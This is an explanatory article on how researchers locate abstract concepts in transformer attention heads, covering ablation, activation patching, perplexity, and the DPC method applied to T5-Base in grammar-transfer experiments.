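# Locating stored concepts in the attention heads of transformer language models

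## Attention heads, ablation and perplexity

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. It consists of a stack of layers, each with several attention heads and one feed-forward network. The heads are small units that work in parallel and bring in information from elsewhere in the text. The feed-forward network works on each position separately. Even T5-Base, a fairly small model by current standards, has 432 heads.

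Some researchers have tried to learn what particular heads contribute by looking for ones that hold an abstract concept, such as a grammatical rule or the relation "opposite of". Those who find a small group of such heads tend to report that the concept is "stored in" them. That phrase covers several different findings, and telling them apart requires some technical background.

*Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" to show how far apart related words can be. The verb has to be "are" because "keys" is plural, although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned this rule should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The researcher's task is to find which heads make that happen.

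### What a head computes

Every token in the text has a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. It initially represents the token alone, and each layer adds to it. In the original 2017 transformer, the vector had 512 entries.

A head has four weight matrices, which stay fixed once training is over. Three of them turn a token's vector into shorter vectors: a query, which describes what the current position is matching against; a key, which describes what a position offers for matching; and a value, which is the content that a position passes on. Write xᵢ for the vector at the current position i, xⱼ for the vector at any position j up to and including i, and d for the length of the query and key vectors. The head then works as follows:

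- Query, key and value: qᵢ = xᵢW_Q, kⱼ = xⱼW_K, vⱼ = xⱼW_V
- Match score: sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d
- Attention weights: αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (sum of the exponentials of all the scores at position i)
- Head output: aᵢ = (Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ) W_O

The third step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The last matrix, the output projection W_O, maps the short weighted sum back to the full length of the residual stream so that the two can be added.

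Suppose that a head does its work at "cabinet", where the model has to predict the verb, and that its score for "keys" is 2 while its scores for the other four tokens are 0. The softmax gives "keys" a weight of about 0.65 and each of the others about 0.09. Most of what the head adds at "cabinet" is then whatever the value vector of "keys" contains. If that includes the fact that the noun is plural, the later layers now have the information in the place where they need it. (The scores are invented. Real heads are seldom this tidy.)

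A layer has several heads, eight in the original transformer, each with vectors of length 64. Textbooks usually describe their combined output as a concatenation: line up the eight results and multiply the long vector by one big output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that this is the same as cutting the big matrix into one block per head, multiplying each result by its own block, and adding up. So a layer's update is a plain sum:

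new stream = old stream + sum of head outputs + feed-forward output

Each head's output is a separate term, so a researcher can remove one head by deleting or replacing its term, without changing the formula for any other head in the layer.

The sum also lets researchers estimate what a head contributes to the prediction. At the end of the network, a matrix turns the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that multiplying each head's output separately by that matrix gives the head's direct contribution to the logit of "are", or to the gap between the logits of "are" and "is".

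Any layer's residual stream is exactly the sum of the earlier contributions, but *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* stresses that those contributions depend on each other non-linearly. The feed-forward network computes its term from a stream that already includes the heads' outputs, and every later layer does the same. Deleting one term therefore changes all the terms downstream in ways that the sum does not predict, and the architecture alone does not guarantee what an edit will do. Layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each unit uses it, is one source of the non-linearity, and Elhage and colleagues set it aside to keep their algebra simple. A head's direct contribution can differ a good deal from the effect of removing it, so measuring that effect requires running the altered model.

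### Switching heads off, turning them down, swapping them

Suppose the only number of interest in an attention head's output is the amount it adds in one direction. For every sentence, this hypothetical head adds 5, plus 2 if the subject is plural or minus 2 if it is singular, so it adds 7 for "The keys to the cabinet".

*Zero ablation* replaces the head's output with zeros, so the 7 becomes 0. This removes both the information about number and the constant 5, which the later layers received on every sentence in training and may rely on. If the model gets worse, either removal could be the reason.

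*Mean ablation* replaces the head's output with its average over a set of texts. If the set has as many singular as plural subjects, the average is 5, so the ablation keeps the constant and removes only the information about number. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this slightly more principled than replacing the output with zero, since an activation of zero has no special meaning. But the result depends on the choice of texts. If they have only plural subjects, the replacement value is 7 and the ablation changes nothing.

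*Pruning* a head means removing it permanently. While the model runs, this is the same operation as zero ablation, but researchers who prune often train the remaining model afterwards.

A *gate* is a number that multiplies the head's output:

new stream = old stream + sum of (gate × head output) + feed-forward output

Multiplying a head's output by a gate of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a gate of 0 is zero ablation. Researchers can learn the gate values through training or set them by hand. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) used training in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, and removed most of the heads in a translation model's encoder with little loss in translation quality. In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) set the values by hand, multiplying the outputs of a chosen group of heads by one shared number, above 1 to strengthen them or below 1 to weaken them.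 They note that multiplying the matching weights in the output projection has the same effect, so the edit can be temporary, for a single run, or permanent.

*Activation patching* replaces the head's output with its output from a different run. The researcher runs the model on "The key to the cabinet", saves the head's output (3, for the invented head), then runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" with the 3 in place of the 7. The later layers now get the wrong grammatical number from this head, whereas ablation would have removed that information. If "is" becomes more likely relative to "are", the head was carrying the distinction between singular and plural.

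Because the two prompts differ in one respect, patching isolates the heads that process that difference. A head that detects English text gives nearly the same output in both runs, so swapping its output has almost no effect. Zero ablation of the same head might do a lot of damage, and someone looking for agreement heads could easily mistake it for one.

Patching can be done in two directions, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising and denoising. Noising puts activations from an altered prompt into the original run to find which replacements break the behaviour. Denoising puts activations from the original prompt into the altered run to find which ones restore it. The two methods can pick out different heads.

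### Log loss and perplexity

Some studies measure the damage from ablation by accuracy, some by the gap between two logits, and some by how well the model predicts a whole text. The third measure is based on log loss, which is −ln p if the model gave probability p to the token that came next in the text. The loss is 0 when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token. If the model gives "are" a probability of 0.5 and the next word, "on", 0.25, the log losses are 0.693 and 1.386. Their average is 1.040, so the perplexity is exp(1.040), or about 2.83. Multiplying the probabilities (0.125), inverting the product (8) and taking the square root, because there are two tokens, gives the same number.

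A perplexity of 2.83 means the model did as well as if it had been choosing evenly among 2.83 tokens at each step. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, give the example of a toy language with three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on a text of four reds and a blue.

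If ablating a head lowers the probability of "are" from 0.5 to 0.25 and leaves that of "on" unchanged, perplexity rises by 1.17, from 2.83 to 4. Several studies report this kind of rise for each head, measured over many examples. The size of the rise depends on the starting perplexity. Here, the average log loss increases by 0.35, which multiplies any starting perplexity by 1.41. On a text with a perplexity of 20, the same increase in loss would raise perplexity by 8.3. Comparisons of rises on two sets of text therefore need to account for their starting perplexities.

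Perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies. Removing an attention head does not change a model's vocabulary, so its perplexity can be compared with and without the head. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* adds that perplexity is not well defined for models like BERT, which learn to fill in blanks rather than continue a text.

A bigger problem is that perplexity averages over every token, while a concept may affect only a few. In the running example, the agreement rule affects one word out of nine. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested whether a pruned model could still find the indirect object: after "John and Mary went to the store", the sentence "John gave a bottle of milk to" should end in "Mary". The intact model had a perplexity of 11.54 on simple stories. Removing 30% of the feed-forward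 neurons, chosen by the size of their weights, raised it to 74.61, and removing 30% of the heads at random raised it to 140.10. Yet the logit gap between the right name and the wrong one was −2.475 with the neurons removed and −0.706 with the heads removed, so the model with the better perplexity scored the wrong name higher by a wider margin. Studies of concepts partly avoid this problem by computing perplexity only on text that depends heavily on the concept.

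### Four meanings of "stored"

When a paper reports that a concept is stored in a head, it may mean any of these:

| Meaning | Test | Supporting result for the agreement rule |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Train a simple classifier on the head's outputs | The classifier tells plural from singular subjects in new sentences |
| Necessary | Ablate the head | The model stops preferring "are" to "is" |
| Sufficient | Keep or restore the head, with few others | "are" wins although most of the network gets no help from "keys" |
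| Selective | Change the head and test other abilities as well | Agreement suffers, while tense and vocabulary hold up |

Readability is the easiest kind of evidence to obtain and the weakest. Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate classifier (a probe) establishes a correlation between the head's output and the concept, but leaves open whether the model uses the information. The classifier may also have learned the task by itself from its own training examples. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain this with a ladder from causal inference. Observations are on the lowest rung and interventions on the next, and evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. They add that an ablation that changes behaviour shows only the effect of that edit on the prompts tested, not that the researchers have found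 *the* mechanism or that the result will hold on other prompts.

Studies differ on how much harm an ablation must do for the removed component to count as necessary. Removing almost anything from a network makes it a little worse, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also ablate a random set of components of the same size and make-up as the chosen set. They define necessity as the accuracy left after the random ablation minus the accuracy left after ablating the chosen set, divided by the intact model's accuracy. If accuracy is 90% for the intact model, 80% without the random set and 35% without the chosen one, necessity is (80 − 35) / 90, or 0.5. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which studies subject–verb agreement, uses a stricter standard that a head could easily fail even if it passed Li and Subramani's test. It counts a component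 as necessary if mean ablation reduces the model's preference for the right verb form to nearly nothing.

Researchers often use "sufficiency" for two different tests. In the first, they ablate everything except the chosen heads and check whether the behaviour remains. In the second, they run the model on an altered prompt, replace the chosen heads' outputs with those from the original prompt, and check whether the behaviour returns. The second test is easier to pass because the rest of the network can still contribute.

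A head can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it, or sufficient without being necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why using logic gates. If the model needs head A *and* head B to get the verb right, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so both are necessary, but restoring only one doesn't bring the behaviour back. If A *or* B is enough, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting one leaves the other working, so neither appears necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of the second case for a simplified model. In its example, patching in any one carrier of the information flips the decision, but removing any one carrier moves the decision by only half a unit, and flipping it takes a whole unit.

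Some heads in real models do little until another head is removed, then compensate for part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this compensation made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Ablation would then measure only the remaining 30%, so a small effect from removing one head is poor evidence that the head plays a small part.

A concept can also be readable from a head that isn't needed to build the concept's representation. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) removed a group it calls repetition heads, which tended to score high on a measure of concept representation. The model got worse at the task, but the concept representation, measured in 73 heads near the end of the network, did not degrade. The task therefore required the repetition heads for something other than building that representation.

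The choice of what to measure can also change what a result means. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) tests both necessity and sufficiency by removing internal features from some inputs and injecting them into neutral ones, but it measures the effect on a probe's output. The paper states that it therefore makes no causal claim about the tokens the model predicts.

Of the meanings of "stored", selectivity is the one studies are least likely to test incidentally, because it requires testing abilities other than the one they are looking for. It is also probably what ordinary readers have in mind when they hear that a concept is stored somewhere. Li and Subramani tested selectivity across six tasks and five models. For each task, they found the most influential heads and feed-forward blocks, then compared the damage from removing that set with the damage from removing other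 tasks' sets. The difference in accuracy averaged 0.7 percentage points under one method of choosing the components and 5.4 under another. The components were therefore hardly selective, even though they were necessary for most of the tasks. Many of them were feed-forward blocks, so the result doesn't establish how selective heads are, but it is a good reason not to infer selectivity from necessity.

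### Abstract concepts and three kinds of memorisation

An, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, define an abstract concept as a general pattern that a model learns in one setting and can reuse in another. Their simplest illustration is a rule that maps any two symbols to their partners. From examples such as ab → AB, a model could learn the rule or only that particular pairing. A second task with the same rule but entirely different symbols distinguishes the two, because knowing the pairing doesn't help there. Most of their experiments use grammar as the concept. Agreement would also qualify, because it holds for keys and cabinets and for nouns that the model has never seen together.

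Other researchers define a concept by example. Su and colleagues treat a concept as whatever a collection of inputs has in common, which lets them handle "French" or "reasoning" in the same way as a grammatical rule. This definition is convenient but looser. Texts in French share a vocabulary, and a head that responds to that vocabulary would match the concept without any abstraction in An and colleagues' sense. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* takes its concepts from the relations between pairs of words. In this literature, an abstract concept is roughly a pattern that holds across vocabularies, formats or tasks, but studies vary a lot in how thoroughly they test whether it does.

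The usual contrast to abstraction is memorisation, and that word has three uses.

One form of memorisation, called *task-specific memorisation*, is fitting a single task. A model that has learned ab → AB but cannot apply the rule to new symbols has memorised in this sense, even if it cannot repeat any training example. It may have learned familiar word pairs or a quirk in how the task's sentences begin.

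Another is *verbatim memorisation*, in which a model is given the opening of a passage from its training data and continues it word for word. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a far simpler model, which only counts four-word sequences. Trained on Shakespeare, it produced "It cannot be but so", a line from *King John*. The corpus is so small that there were only seven possible next words after "It cannot be".

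The last is recalling facts, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A model that has stored this fact, rather than just the sentence, should give the same answer when the prompt is reworded, for example as a question about which city has the Colosseum. One correct completion isn't enough to tell the two apart, since that exact sentence may have appeared many times in the training data.

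A head could matter for one of these and be irrelevant to the others. An and colleagues compare their abstract concepts with only the first kind, so their separation of heads that hold a grammar from heads that hold task-specific knowledge doesn't show where a model stores *King John* or the location of the Colosseum.

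## Training experiments that test whether a model has learned an abstract rule

Searching for the attention heads that store a rule makes sense only if the model has learned the rule and not just memorised one task. In 2023, An and colleagues tested whether a model had learned a rule by training it on a grammar in one vocabulary, then measuring how much that helped it with the same grammar in another.

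### One grammar, two vocabularies

The model's job is to translate an English-like sentence into a formal notation that puts each verb first and its subject in brackets. The sentences and most of the grammar come from COGS, a 2020 test by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen of how models handle new combinations of familiar words. There are three versions of the task:

- *Task A* keeps the grammar but replaces the vocabulary with random words from a word list.
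- *Task B* has the same grammar and the original vocabulary.
- *Task C* has the same sentences as task A, but reverses the word order in the rules for the target.

| Task | Sentence | Target |
|---|---|---|
| A | Soke incurve huave the soon upon | INCURVE (SOKE) LG UPON (SOON) |
| B | Emma liked that a girl saw | LIKE (EMMA) CCOMP SEE (GIRL) |
| C | Soke incurve huave the soon upon | (SOON) UPON LG (SOKE) INCURVE |

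(The examples for A and C are shortened here from four clauses to two.) "Soke" corresponds to "Emma", "huave" to "that", and LG to CCOMP, which joins two clauses. "Soon" is a noun here and "upon" is a verb, so knowing English helps little. The tasks share articles and brackets but use different nouns, verbs and conjunctions.

An and colleagues then compared three ways of preparing a model for task B: training on B alone, on A and then B, or on C and then B. If the model learns the grammar from task A, training on A first should give a far higher score than training on B alone. Task C controls for the possibility that any practice at turning long sentences into brackets would help. It has the same sentences and the same number of examples as task A, so it gives the same practice but without the right rule.

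The training set for B deliberately nests clauses at most two deep, while the test set nests them up to 12 deep. One of the less deeply nested test sentences is "Emma admired that Daniel liked that James meant that a lion froze". If B's own examples taught the whole grammar, a model with no earlier task would already do well, and the test would not reveal any benefit from learning A first. For the same reason, a second test trains the model on phrases attached only to objects ("the ring beside a bed") and tests it on phrases attached to subjects. T5-Base can learn the nested sentences, since it gets 95.7% of them right if its training examples for B come from the same distribution as the test.

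### Accuracy with and without the first task

An answer counts as correct only if it matches the whole target. The grammar scores below are averages of both tests over six runs. The other two rows come from a version with Boolean logic.

| Model and task | B only | A, then B | C, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, grammar | 18.7% | 71.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT2-Medium, grammar | 8.0% | 47.9% | 8.1% |
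| T5-Base, logic | 70.1% | 88.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT2-Medium, logic | 64.7% | 76.3% | 64.0% |

Task A helps both models a great deal, while task C hardly helps either. After task A, T5 scores 88.2% on nested clauses but only 55.6% on modified subjects, a difference that its average across the two grammar tests doesn't show.

Task C is an imperfect control because a model that has spent 100,000 steps writing targets backwards has to unlearn that order, which could cancel out some of the benefit of practice. Tasks with milder changes to the grammar reduce this problem. On nested clauses, T5 scores 23.1% with no earlier task and 15.4% after the full reversal. It scores 33.5% if the first task reverses the target's order only within each clause, and 41.6% if the first task leaves out the nouns in the target. Changing the sentences lowers the score less than changing the targets. T5 still scores 76.2%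 when the first task reverses the order within each clause of the sentence. The amount of transfer therefore depends on how much of the grammar the two tasks share, which practice alone wouldn't explain.

In the logic version, the model evaluates expressions such as "True a1 False", where a1 stands for "and". Task A arranges eight operators in a chain, and task B arranges them in a tree. A chain allows shortcuts because an expression that opens with "False and (" is always false, so a model could learn openings instead of operators. Task C keeps the symbols but gives them other meanings. Task B's training set leaves out the operator being tested, except in 100 short expressions included as a reminder of every symbol. The answers are balanced between true and false, so guessing would score 50%, and the 70.1% baseline is only 20.1 points above that. This version changes the shape of the expressions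 but keeps the vocabulary, so it tests a different kind of generality from the grammar version.

The effect also appears, more weakly, in natural language. Training T5 on German-to-French translation before English-to-Romanian raised its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 24.0 to 35.1. Training it first on German-to-reversed-French translation raised the score only to 26.2.

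Models that start from random weights fail the grammar test. T5-Base without its usual pre-training scores 4.7% with no earlier task, 6.7% after task A and 5.8% after task C, though it scores more than 98% on new sentences from task A. It evidently learns task A without learning anything it can reuse. An and colleagues conclude that broad pre-training is critical for abstraction.

The claim that pre-training is required may be too strong. The only learning rate listed for the grammar task is 0.00001, a typical value for adjusting a trained model. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) tuned the rate separately for pretrained and random weights, because random ones make little progress at such small values. On a reasoning task that requires increasingly long lookahead, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen3-0.6B improved from random weights, but their pretrained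 versions reached the same lookahead with about 53 and 117 times less compute, respectively. That task is quite different from the grammar task, but the result suggests that pre-training could make learning much faster without being strictly necessary.

### The rule arrives after the skill

An and colleagues saved a copy of T5-Base every 1,000 steps while training it on task A. They tested each copy on new sentences from task A, then fine-tuned it on task B and tested it on that task. The task A score reached 90% of its eventual level 48,000 steps before the task B score did. For much of training, the model could therefore translate new sentences in the first vocabulary but carried over much less to the second. The task B score fluctuated widely early on and rose faster once the model had nearly mastered task A.

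They call this process "memorize-then-abstract". The memorisation is task-specific rather than verbatim, since the model handles sentences it has never seen. They use this to distinguish the finding from *grokking*, in which a model fits its training examples long before it does well on unseen examples of the same task. The gap in their experiment is between new examples of one task and examples of another, so by the usual standard for grokking, the model had already generalised when the 48,000 steps began.

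The timing is less certain than the gap. A late rise in transfer could mean that the model learns the rule late, or that it learns the rule early but too weakly to retain it through fine-tuning on B. An and colleagues identify forgetting as the main threat to their method and try to limit it by testing the earliest of the best fine-tuned copies.

In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in larger models. They trained models to memorise invented facts with a meaningless symbol in place of the relation, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions about some of the facts, such as who Gene Finley's mother is. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-1.5B could answer questions about the other facts too, and the approach worked in eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. More memorisation helped. For one relation,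 accuracy on reworded questions was 0.35 with three passes through the facts before fine-tuning and 0.98 with ten. But the models had probably learned what "mother" means in pre-training, so fine-tuning only had to connect [X] to that meaning. The study shows that learning facts by rote need not stop a model from using them more generally, but it doesn't show that rote learning produces an abstract rule.

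### Later tests on other models

T5-Base has only about 220 million parameters and GPT2-Medium 345 million. Larger models did better within the range that An and colleagues tested. After task A, T5-Small scored 34.4% on nested clauses and T5-Large scored 94.0%. Later experiments give more mixed evidence on whether the effect keeps growing with size.

In *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025) ran a similar comparison on LLaMA2-7B. They used text versions of visual puzzles in which a hidden rule determines the missing panel, and tuned the model on a simple layout before moving to two harder ones. They tuned another copy on the same puzzles with the answers shuffled, which keeps the familiar tokens but removes the rule. After tuning on the simple layout, the model needed only 80 examples of a harder layout to do about as well as it did with 8,000 examples and no earlier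 tuning. Tuning on the shuffled answers helped nearly as much, so most of the gain came from familiarity with the input.

This is weaker evidence against abstraction than it may seem, because Yun and colleagues trained only the embedding layer, the table that turns input tokens into vectors, and froze everything else. Training on the first task therefore could not have stored a rule in the attention heads. The experiment does show that a big transfer gain can be misleading without a contrast like task C.

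Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, which tests subject–verb agreement. They trained GPT-2-small from scratch on two English corpora in turn. In one condition, half of the first corpus consisted of sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are", which show that a verb agrees with its subject rather than with the nearest noun. The second corpus fitted both rules equally well. When the two corpora shared a vocabulary, the informative sentences raised accuracy on agreement tests from 56.0% to 61.5%, where guessing gets 50%. The researchers then gave every token in the second corpus a new identity, so that "the" in each corpus was an unrelated symbol. The gain fell to 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Keeping only 1,000 tokens shared between the corpora brought the gain back to 5.8 points.

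The contrast with T5's 53-point gain may come from differences in training. Yamaguchi and colleagues froze the transformer layers in the second stage, which left the model less room to adapt, and their new tokens started with no meaning. T5's pre-training had already covered the words in both vocabularies, and tasks A and B shared articles and brackets. The T5 that started from random weights gained only two points from task A, which is much closer to what Yamaguchi and colleagues found. A model probably needs some link between the vocabularies to reuse a grammar, either shared tokens or earlier training that covers both.

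Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained models on strings of brackets in which every opening bracket must eventually close, then on English. Their largest model, with a billion parameters, needed 33% fewer tokens in total to reach the same loss as a model trained only on English. In smaller models, starting with random strings made later performance on English worse. Strings that imitated the short-range statistics of the brackets without following the rule helped less than strings that followed it. The attention heads most useful for brackets also remained more useful for English than a random set of the same size, which suggests that the model was reusing them.

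The size of that benefit is now in doubt. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a replication, *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), recovered the gain under the original conditions but not consistently across other model sizes, tokenizers and languages. Stern and colleagues also reproduced a 5.4% improvement in perplexity from a different synthetic first stage, then closed the gap by choosing better random starting values for the baseline's embeddings. In models of up to 881 million parameters, synthetic data never beat more natural language given the same computing budget. Some apparent transfer may therefore come from poor starting values in the baseline. This problem is less likely to affect the comparison between tasks A and C, since both begin from the same pretrained weights.

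Tests that only prompt a model are easier to run at scale, but their results conflict. *Building, Reusing, and Generalizing Abstract Representations from Concrete Sequences* (2024) gave GPT-2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models a training sequence followed by a transfer sequence. The models' predictions were no better when the two sequences shared an abstract pattern. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) found that every model it tested followed invented rules to some extent on all but the hardest of its tasks. Researchers cannot tell from either result when a model learned a rule or which weights changed.

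### Freezing layers to find the rule

After finding transfer, An and colleagues looked for where in the model it occurs. T5-Base has 12 encoder layers, which process the input sentence, and 12 decoder layers, which generate the target. The researchers trained the model on task A, then froze one layer at a time, keeping its weights fixed while they trained the rest of the model on task B. Accuracy on B improved when they froze either layer next to the encoder-decoder boundary (the last encoder layer or the first decoder layer).

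It may seem odd that preventing a layer from learning should help. The argument depends on an assumption about forgetting:

1. Fine-tuning on B adapts the weights to B's particular words, and partly overwrites the grammar that the model learned from A.
2. If one layer stores part of the grammar by itself, the model can use that layer for B as it is.
3. Freezing the layer protects its contents, so accuracy on B should rise.

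Freezing the same two layers after task C brought no improvement, as expected, since C leaves no useful grammar to protect. This counts against the simpler idea that freezing just stops the model from overfitting. The researchers next froze the attention and feed-forward parts of these layers separately and found that attention mattered more. They then examined individual attention heads, using a perplexity measure and further freezing.

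Stern and colleagues provide some independent support for the first step of the argument. They found that models lost what they had learned from synthetic data once natural-language training began, and that mixing the two kinds of data prevented the loss. The inference that a layer stores the rule because freezing it helps is less well supported. Freezing a layer might help because later layers rely on its output staying the same, in which case those layers could hold part of the rule. The method can also miss a layer that stores the grammar, since freezing that layer may bring no gain if it has to adjust to new words. These experiments used only one of the three substitute vocabularies, and accuracy was already 92.8% before any freezing.

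Moving weights between models is a more direct test. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a 127-million-parameter model on English, discarded its vocabulary and embeddings, and trained it on English again with a new vocabulary. It learned faster than a model that started from random weights. They traced most of the advantage to an *induction circuit*, a group of components that completes repeated sequences, such as predicting "c" after "a b c a b". One head records which token came before each position, and a later head uses that record to find what followed "b" last time. This procedure works for any tokens, so it can survive a change of vocabulary.

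Copying six heads of this circuit and the whole first layer into an otherwise random model recovered 79% of the advantage. The first layer with six random heads recovered 37%. Re-randomising the circuit and the first layer in the original model left only 6%. This is unusually strong evidence for a location, which includes the first layer as well as the heads. Without the first layer, the six heads recovered 15%, because they depend on a constant signal from its feed-forward network. Fittschen and colleagues also built the circuit by hand without copying any weights, and it matched the full advantage, so the advantage came from a way of computing rather than leftover knowledge of English. By 300 million words, the advantage had shrunk to about 1%, since models with random starting weights learn the circuit themselves.

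Completing a repeated sequence takes a rather thin kind of abstraction, and models seem to learn richer kinds without being very good at it. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a one-billion-parameter model with no reward for predicting tokens it could get by copying, which excluded 31.7% of the training text. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. On 34 tasks such as naming a country's capital after a few examples, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When none of the examples contained the right answer, it scored higher than the ordinary model, at 22.1% against 15.1%. The main comparison has only one training run per model, though a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

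## Comparing perplexity changes to separate shared rules from task-specific memorisation

The layer-freezing experiments pointed to attention near T5-Base's encoder-decoder boundary but not to particular heads. Removing heads one at a time could narrow the search, but task B requires both the grammar, which the model could bring from task A, and B's own words, which it could learn only from B. Removing a head that holds either would make the model worse, so An and colleagues tried to tell the two apart by measuring the damage on two sets of sentences and subtracting one result from the other.

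### How to calculate DPC

Both sets come from task B and share a vocabulary. The fine-tuning set has 24,155 examples, and the model has trained on it. The test set has 1,002 new sentences with much deeper nesting. Once the model has learned A and then B, the researchers do the following for each head:

1. Calculate the intact model's perplexity on the correct target of each test sentence.
2. Prune the head, leave the rest of the model as it is, and calculate the perplexities again.
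3. Subtract the first perplexity from the second for each sentence, and average the results over the test set.
4. Do the same on the fine-tuning set.
5. Subtract the fine-tuning average from the test average.

For a head h and a set of examples S:

- rise(h, S) = average over S of (perplexity without h − perplexity with h)
- DPC(h) = rise(h, test set) − rise(h, fine-tuning set)

DPC stands for *difference in perplexity changes*. At every step, the model is given the whole input sentence and the correct earlier target tokens, so DPC reflects how improbable the right answer becomes, not whether the model would generate it unaided.

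The rise in perplexity on the test set includes everything the head does for deeply nested sentences, whether that involves grammar, vocabulary or closing brackets. The rise on the fine-tuning set is a baseline. If the head holds what the model learned about B's words, removing it should raise perplexity on both sets, and subtracting the baseline should cancel most of that effect. The remainder measures how much more the head matters for the deeply nested sentences. The fine-tuning examples don't teach the model to handle these sentences, so An and colleagues attribute the remainder to the grammar the model learned from task A.

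Take two invented heads in a model with a perplexity of 1.10 on the fine-tuning set and 1.50 on the test set:

- Pruning head 1 raises the fine-tuning perplexity to 1.15 and the test perplexity to 2.40. The rises are 0.05 and 0.90, so its DPC is 0.85.
- Pruning head 2 raises them to 1.60 and 2.05. The rises are 0.50 and 0.55, so its DPC is 0.05.

Disabling head 2 raises perplexity sharply on the test set, so a search based on that set alone would flag it. Its DPC is near zero, however, because the head matters nearly as much for the fine-tuning set. A negative DPC means the head matters more for the fine-tuning set. A DPC near zero is ambiguous, since the head could be useless for both sets or equally important for both.

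(A starting perplexity near 1.1 is realistic here. An and colleagues trained with label smoothing, which rewards the model for giving the right token a probability of about 0.9 instead of 1, and a model that does so on every token has a perplexity of 1.11.)

### The heads that stand out in T5-Base

T5-Base has 432 attention heads, with 12 in each of its 12 encoder layers and 24 in each of its 12 decoder layers. Half of the decoder heads attend to the target so far and half to the encoder's output. An and colleagues calculated DPC for all 432 heads. About a dozen had a much higher DPC than the rest, and most of these were in the last encoder layers and the first decoder layers, which fits the earlier result from freezing whole layers. The researchers give no numerical cutoff for the dozen. For their further tests, they used the 36 heads with the highest DPC, noting that some of these are redundant.

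They then trained the model on task A again, fine-tuned it on B with those 36 heads frozen, and compared the result with several alternatives:

| Training | Treatment of heads | Accuracy on nested clauses |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | None | 92.8% |
| A, then B | Freeze the top 36 | 96.6% |
| A, then B | Freeze 36 random heads | 92.9% |
| A, then B | Prune the top 36 | 13.6% |
| C, then B | None | 13.9% |
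| C, then B | Freeze the top 36 | 14.4% |

The freezing test is the better controlled of the two. Freezing random heads brings no benefit, and neither does freezing the top 36 when the earlier task was C, which has the wrong grammar. An and colleagues would expect both results if the heads hold grammar from task A that fine-tuning would otherwise partly overwrite.

The gain is only 3.8 points, though, and it comes from one of the three substitute vocabularies. Over six runs across all three, accuracy without freezing ranged from 72.8% to 96.9%, so the best of these runs did slightly better than the run with freezing. Much of that range may come from differences between vocabularies, which wouldn't affect a comparison within one of them. An and colleagues don't report how much the result varies between runs with the same vocabulary, or between different draws of random heads.

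The random heads also came from the whole model, while the top 36 were mostly near the encoder-decoder boundary. Freezing either layer at the boundary had already helped, so freezing random heads from those layers might have helped too. The last encoder layer and the first decoder layer have 36 heads in total, and freezing all of them would have shown whether DPC adds anything to knowing which layers to freeze.

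A smaller problem is that An and colleagues chose the heads using perplexities on the test set, then measured the benefit of freezing on the same set. Choosing the heads on half the sentences and testing on the other half would have removed any advantage from fitting those particular examples.

### What the pruning result leaves open

The drop to 13.6% looks more impressive than the gain from freezing. That accuracy is almost the same as that of a model that learned the wrong grammar first, as if pruning had removed only what task A taught. But An and colleagues report no result for pruning 36 random heads, so the drop could also reflect general damage.

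An answer counts only if the whole target is right, and test targets average 76.6 tokens. If errors at different tokens were independent, a model that got 99.9% of tokens right would complete about 93% of targets correctly, while one that got 97.4% right would complete about 13%. A drop of 2.5 percentage points in accuracy per token could therefore produce the whole collapse, and removing a twelfth of a network's heads might well cause such a drop whatever the heads contain.

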